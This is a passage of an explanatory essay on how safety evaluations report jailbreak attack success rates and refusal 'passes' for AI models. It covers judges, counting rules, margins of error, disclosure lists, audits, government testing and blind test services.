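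Two developers could both follow the Code and still publish passes that nobody can compare, because the Code gives examples of good evidence but doesn't prescribe a judge, a number of attempts or a way of counting. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) offers more detailed practices for achieving the three qualities, but only as suggestions. If a developer releases its data and code only to the AI Office, regulators may be able to make a comparison that the public cannot.

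### What researchers ask for

Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations for anyone who wants to compare attack success rates. Testers should begin by defining what they are measuring, for example with a *probabilistic threat model*:

M = (s, D, C)

Testers should specify what counts as a successful attack, which distribution of harmful requests they care about, and the test conditions, such as the attacker's resources and information. They should then state exactly which probability they are estimating, and check that complying with each request would count as harmful under their definition of success. They should also report the judge's errors separately for each target model and attack, and correct the reported rates if those errors differ.

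Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that published studies often defined the attack success rate ambiguously and that their published code often left out the calculation.

Bin Safi's eight disclosures are mostly about the judge:

1. The judge's exact version and size, how many times it labelled each answer, and how the tester combined the labels.
2. The number of answers in each class.
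3. The full rubric, and how much any revision changed the result.
4. The rule for answers that neither refuse nor contain anything harmful.
5. The temperatures of the target model and the judge, and how often the judge disagrees with itself.
6. The source of the requests, and how the tester selected them.
7. The details of any human labelling, or a statement that there was none.
8. Both the compliance rate and the non-refusal rate.

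The source of the requests can matter as much as the rubric. In Bin Safi's first set of answers, the target model did not refuse 58.1% of the attacks built on requests from one benchmark, compared with 42.8% for another. Adjusting for the subjects each benchmark covers reduced this 15.3-point difference to 11.4 points, which could be due to chance.

The four lists overlap less than one might expect:

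| Item | EU Code's examples | ISED | Chouldechova and colleagues | Bin Safi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat or use | How the test differs from real conditions | Purpose and context of use | Full threat model | – |
| Requests | Kept out of training | Description of the dataset | Check that complying would be harmful | Source and selection |
| Model and settings | Test environment | Version, prompts, temperature | Conditions of the attack | Temperature |
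| Judge and rubric | – | Judge's version and prompt | Definition of success | Exact judge and full rubric |
| Judging errors | Agreement between human labellers | Extent of human checks | Error rates per model and attack | Class counts, self-disagreement, human labels |
| Counting rule | – | How the measure is calculated | Exact probability estimated | Compliance and non-refusal |
| Sampling error | Sample size, significance, power | Confidence intervals | – | – |
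| Conflicts of interest | – | Yes | – | – |

A safety comparison requires every item in the table, including some that existing lists leave out. Bin Safi's eight items don't cover the number of attempts at each request or whether the model ran behind a filter. The margin of error is missing from the four recommendations by Chouldechova and colleagues, although their paper treats it as a basic requirement.

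### What a pass needs besides a rate

These lists describe how to report a rate. To call that rate a pass, the tester also needs a limit, set before seeing the result. Otherwise a developer who measures 4% can choose a limit of 5%, one who measures 7% can choose 10%, and both will pass. The Code comes closest to requiring a limit, because developers who sign it must define criteria for acceptable risk in their safety frameworks. Statistics cannot determine the limit, because it depends on how serious the harm is. A rate of 5% may be tolerable for insults but would be far too high for instructions that could kill thousands of people.

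The tester also has to specify the threat and the user. ISED distinguishes a test of a single attempt from one that represents a person asking the same question in hundreds of ways. The counting rule should match the specified user. The tester must also decide how the margin of error affects the verdict.

Suppose a tester tests a new version of model A by sending it 500 requests, ten times each. The judge flags 60 of the 5,000 answers, and those 60 come from 20 requests. On another 25 requests, at least one answer neither refuses nor gives any harmful information. The limit is 5%.

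| What must be below 5% | Result | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all answers that are harmful | 1.2% | Pass |
| Share of requests with a harmful answer in ten attempts | 4.0% | Pass |
| 95% upper bound on that share | 5.8% | Fail |
| Share of requests with any non-refusal in ten attempts | 9.0% | Fail |

All four verdicts are about the same 5,000 answers. Changing the judge could change them again. With a 10% limit on compliance, Gemma 3 12B would pass under four of the eight judges in Bin Safi's second set and fail under the other four.

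How a test treats the margin of error determines who bears the risk of a mistake. If only the measured failure rate has to be below 5%, a model whose true rate is exactly 5% will pass a 500-request test about 47% of the time. If the upper bound of the margin of error has to be below 5%, the model can fail on at most 16 requests, and its chance of passing falls to about 4%. But a model with a true rate of 3% would then fail the test about a third of the time. The developer could reduce that risk by paying for a larger test.

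A pass should also expire when the product changes. A new model version, a new system prompt or a change to the filters can each alter refusals, so the old result may not apply to the current product. The Code specifies that "model" means a single version when developers compare models.

Under the Code, a developer does not have to hire outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the developer has already found acceptable. The new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error, because a higher score here means more dangerous capability. The new model must also introduce no materially different risks and have no known difference in safeguards that materially increases risk. If the reference model no longer qualifies, the developer has six months to find another or carry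 out the full assessment.

### Two versions of the same claim

The result for the new version of model A could appear in either of these forms:

| Claim | What a reader can conclude |
| --- | --- |
| "Model A passed." | Somebody tested some version of model A and considered the result acceptable. |
| "We tested the March version of model A through its public service, with filters on and medium reasoning effort. The threat was an unskilled user who asks for help with fraud up to ten times, without a jailbreak. We drew 500 requests at random from a pool written by fraud investigators. Judge J, version 2, found harmful answers to 20 of them (4.0%, 95% upper bound 5.8%). Our limit, set before the test, was a measured rate below 5%. People confirmed the 20 failures and found no harmful answers to 100 other requests chosen at random. The result expires after six months, or earlier if the developer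 changes the model or its filters." | This version met the stated limit for this threat. Its true rate may be above 5%, so it would fail a stricter rule. The test gives no result for jailbreaks, other subjects or later versions. |

The longer claim also lets readers question the pass. People checked 100 of the 480 requests that the judge had cleared and found no harmful answers, but the other 380 could still include about 12 failures that the judge missed. Those would raise the measured rate to 6.4%, above the limit. A cautious reader could ask for more human labels before relying on the result.

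A reader who is told only that model A "passed" cannot even tell whether the tester sent any harmful requests. If model B's developer also announces that B "passed", the reader cannot infer that the two models are equally safe, or that either is safe enough for a particular use.

### Three grades of comparison

The strongest comparison comes from one study that tests both models. The tester should draw the requests from the population named in the claim and give both models the same number of attempts. If the attacks differ between models, the tester should draw them from the same pool and use the same search budget for each model. The tester also has to choose a configuration for each model that suits the claim, check the judge on each model's answers, and calculate the error of the difference by pairing the models' results on each request. If these conditions hold, the study can rank the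 two models for the stated threat or show that the difference is too uncertain to rank them.

ISED gives an example in which one model gets 83 of 100 questions right and another gets 87. The 95% interval for the first score runs from 74% to 89%, so the second model may not be better. But a paired analysis may find a difference between two models even when their intervals overlap.

Shared logs can make the results of two studies partly comparable. Suppose one study reports an attack success rate of 40% for model C over ten attempts per request, and another reports 12% for model D with a single attempt. If C's log shows that 10% of its individual answers were harmful, C did slightly better than D on a single attempt. Readers still can't calculate D's rate over ten attempts, because its study made only one attempt per request.

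Rejudging requires logs that contain the answers, so that one judge can apply one rubric to both sets. The requests must also overlap or come from comparable populations, because rejudging cannot correct for one set of requests being easier than the other. If only some requests appear in both studies, the comparison should use those. Even then, the result applies only to the versions and settings in the logs. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that comparisons often cannot be repaired this way unless the original testers logged their data in great detail. They ran new experiments for their own case study because the existing data were insufficient.

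Two studies that publish only totals usually cannot support a ranking. Readers can compare them tentatively if both used the same requests, judge, rubric, settings and counting rule, but they must treat the samples as independent, which usually widens the margin of error.

Readers can sometimes still compare results from different test procedures when the known differences favour the model that did worse. Suppose two studies used the same requests and an accurate judge. Model C, with its filters on, complied with 60% of the requests on a single attempt. Model D, with its filters off, complied with 5% at least once in ten attempts. C did much worse even though both known differences favoured it, so D is very likely safer on these requests. The argument fails if C faced jailbreaks and D did not, or if D's developer had trained it on the requests. When the differences in procedure favour the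 model with the better result, readers can't tell how much of the gap those differences caused.

### Who checks the result

A developer can run a test with full access to the model and its logs, but also has the most to gain from a pass. An outside auditor has less to gain, although the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Code requires outside evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. An auditor that earns most of its income from one developer would presumably not qualify, but the definition doesn't set a limit.

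The Code also requires developers to give outside evaluators adequate access, information and time, and suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without permission, which helps keep private test requests out of later training. A developer that looks for qualified evaluators and finds none can go ahead without them, but must take the added uncertainty into account.

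In the United States, outside auditing rests on a voluntary September 2026 accord between the president and six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On December 3, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also aim to have independent board committees review compliance by the January date.

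These audits may do little to make pass rates comparable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that auditors will assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. An auditor could confirm that a company detects misuse quickly without measuring how often its model complies with harmful requests. The accord also has no common auditor or testing method, so six clean audits might each have followed a different procedure. But the companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could adopt a shared refusal test there.

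Government institutes can test several developers' models with the same method, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied models with reduced safeguards or none, so results from those models don't measure how often the public versions refuse.

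Some government testing is also secret. A June executive order asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* notes that participation is voluntary and that a classified benchmark will determine which models qualify. In September, a coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the president to publish the framework for these reviews. Until the government publishes it, outsiders cannot check what a completed review means.

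A *blind test service* keeps the test items itself and runs other people's models on them. NIST launched one, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, experts can submit datasets and learn how leading models perform on them, and developers can submit models and see how they compare with others on the same measures. NIST does not let anyone train on the data.

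AITE's first tasks concern quantum science, genomics and public safety. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the program will grow in four phases and that NIST warns against reading too much into the early results. A similar service for refusals would make pass rates much easier to compare, because every developer's model would be tested on the same hidden requests and scored by the same judge. But developers could still submit a version with stricter filters than the one the public gets.

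### Objections to fuller disclosure

Disclosure takes less work than it may seem, because a tester already has most of the items on Bin Safi's list and only needs to publish them. Bin Safi, an independent researcher, met seven of the eight requirements and missed the other only because the developers of two commercial judges do not disclose their models' sizes.

Human labels and repeated attempts cost money. Souly and colleagues paid about $1.84 per answer. At that price, 200 labels for each of two models would cost about $735. Specialists in biology or cybersecurity would charge much more, and ten attempts at each request require ten times as many answers. NAAIMES accepts that testers must balance thoroughness against cost, and considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations are good practice.

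Disclosure is hardest for small evaluators, and strict rules could leave testing to the developers and a few large institutes. ISED proposes making disclosure proportionate to a system's risk and potential impact. It also points to report templates, including one from CAISI, which would save small teams from designing their own. A small team could also make a narrower claim. If it can afford only 50 requests and no human labels, it can say so and publish the models' answers as examples of failures, without ranking the models.

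The need for secrecy is a stronger objection to disclosure, because publishing test items can spoil them and help attackers. Max Fenkell of Scale AI says the data for DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, is private because publication could spoil the questions. Scale developed DualChem with CAISI, which the government recently renamed CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. ISED recommends giving the public a description of the dataset and perhaps some artificial examples, and giving trusted institutions and the developer more detail. It warns that testers may have to withhold a large proportion of the items, because developers can use the items they see to generate similar training data.

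A tester can restrict access to the answers and still disclose the counting rule, the number of attempts and the judge's error rates. Bin Safi publicly released its labels, rubrics and scripts but restricted access to the answers. Anyone can recalculate the rates from the public files in under a minute, but only people with access to the answers can judge those answers again.

The remaining objection to fixed rules is that they invite gaming, and ISED warns that overly rigid approaches could encourage it or limit innovation. If a rule counts only full compliance, for example, a developer could train a model to give partial answers that an attacker can combine. The compliance rate would fall while the non-refusal rate stayed high, so publishing both would at least give readers a reason to look at the answers. Drawing new requests for each test would make it harder to train for particular ones.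 Testers will still have to revise the rules as models and attacks change, but they can score one set of answers under both the old and new rules so that readers can tell a change in the model from a change in the rule.
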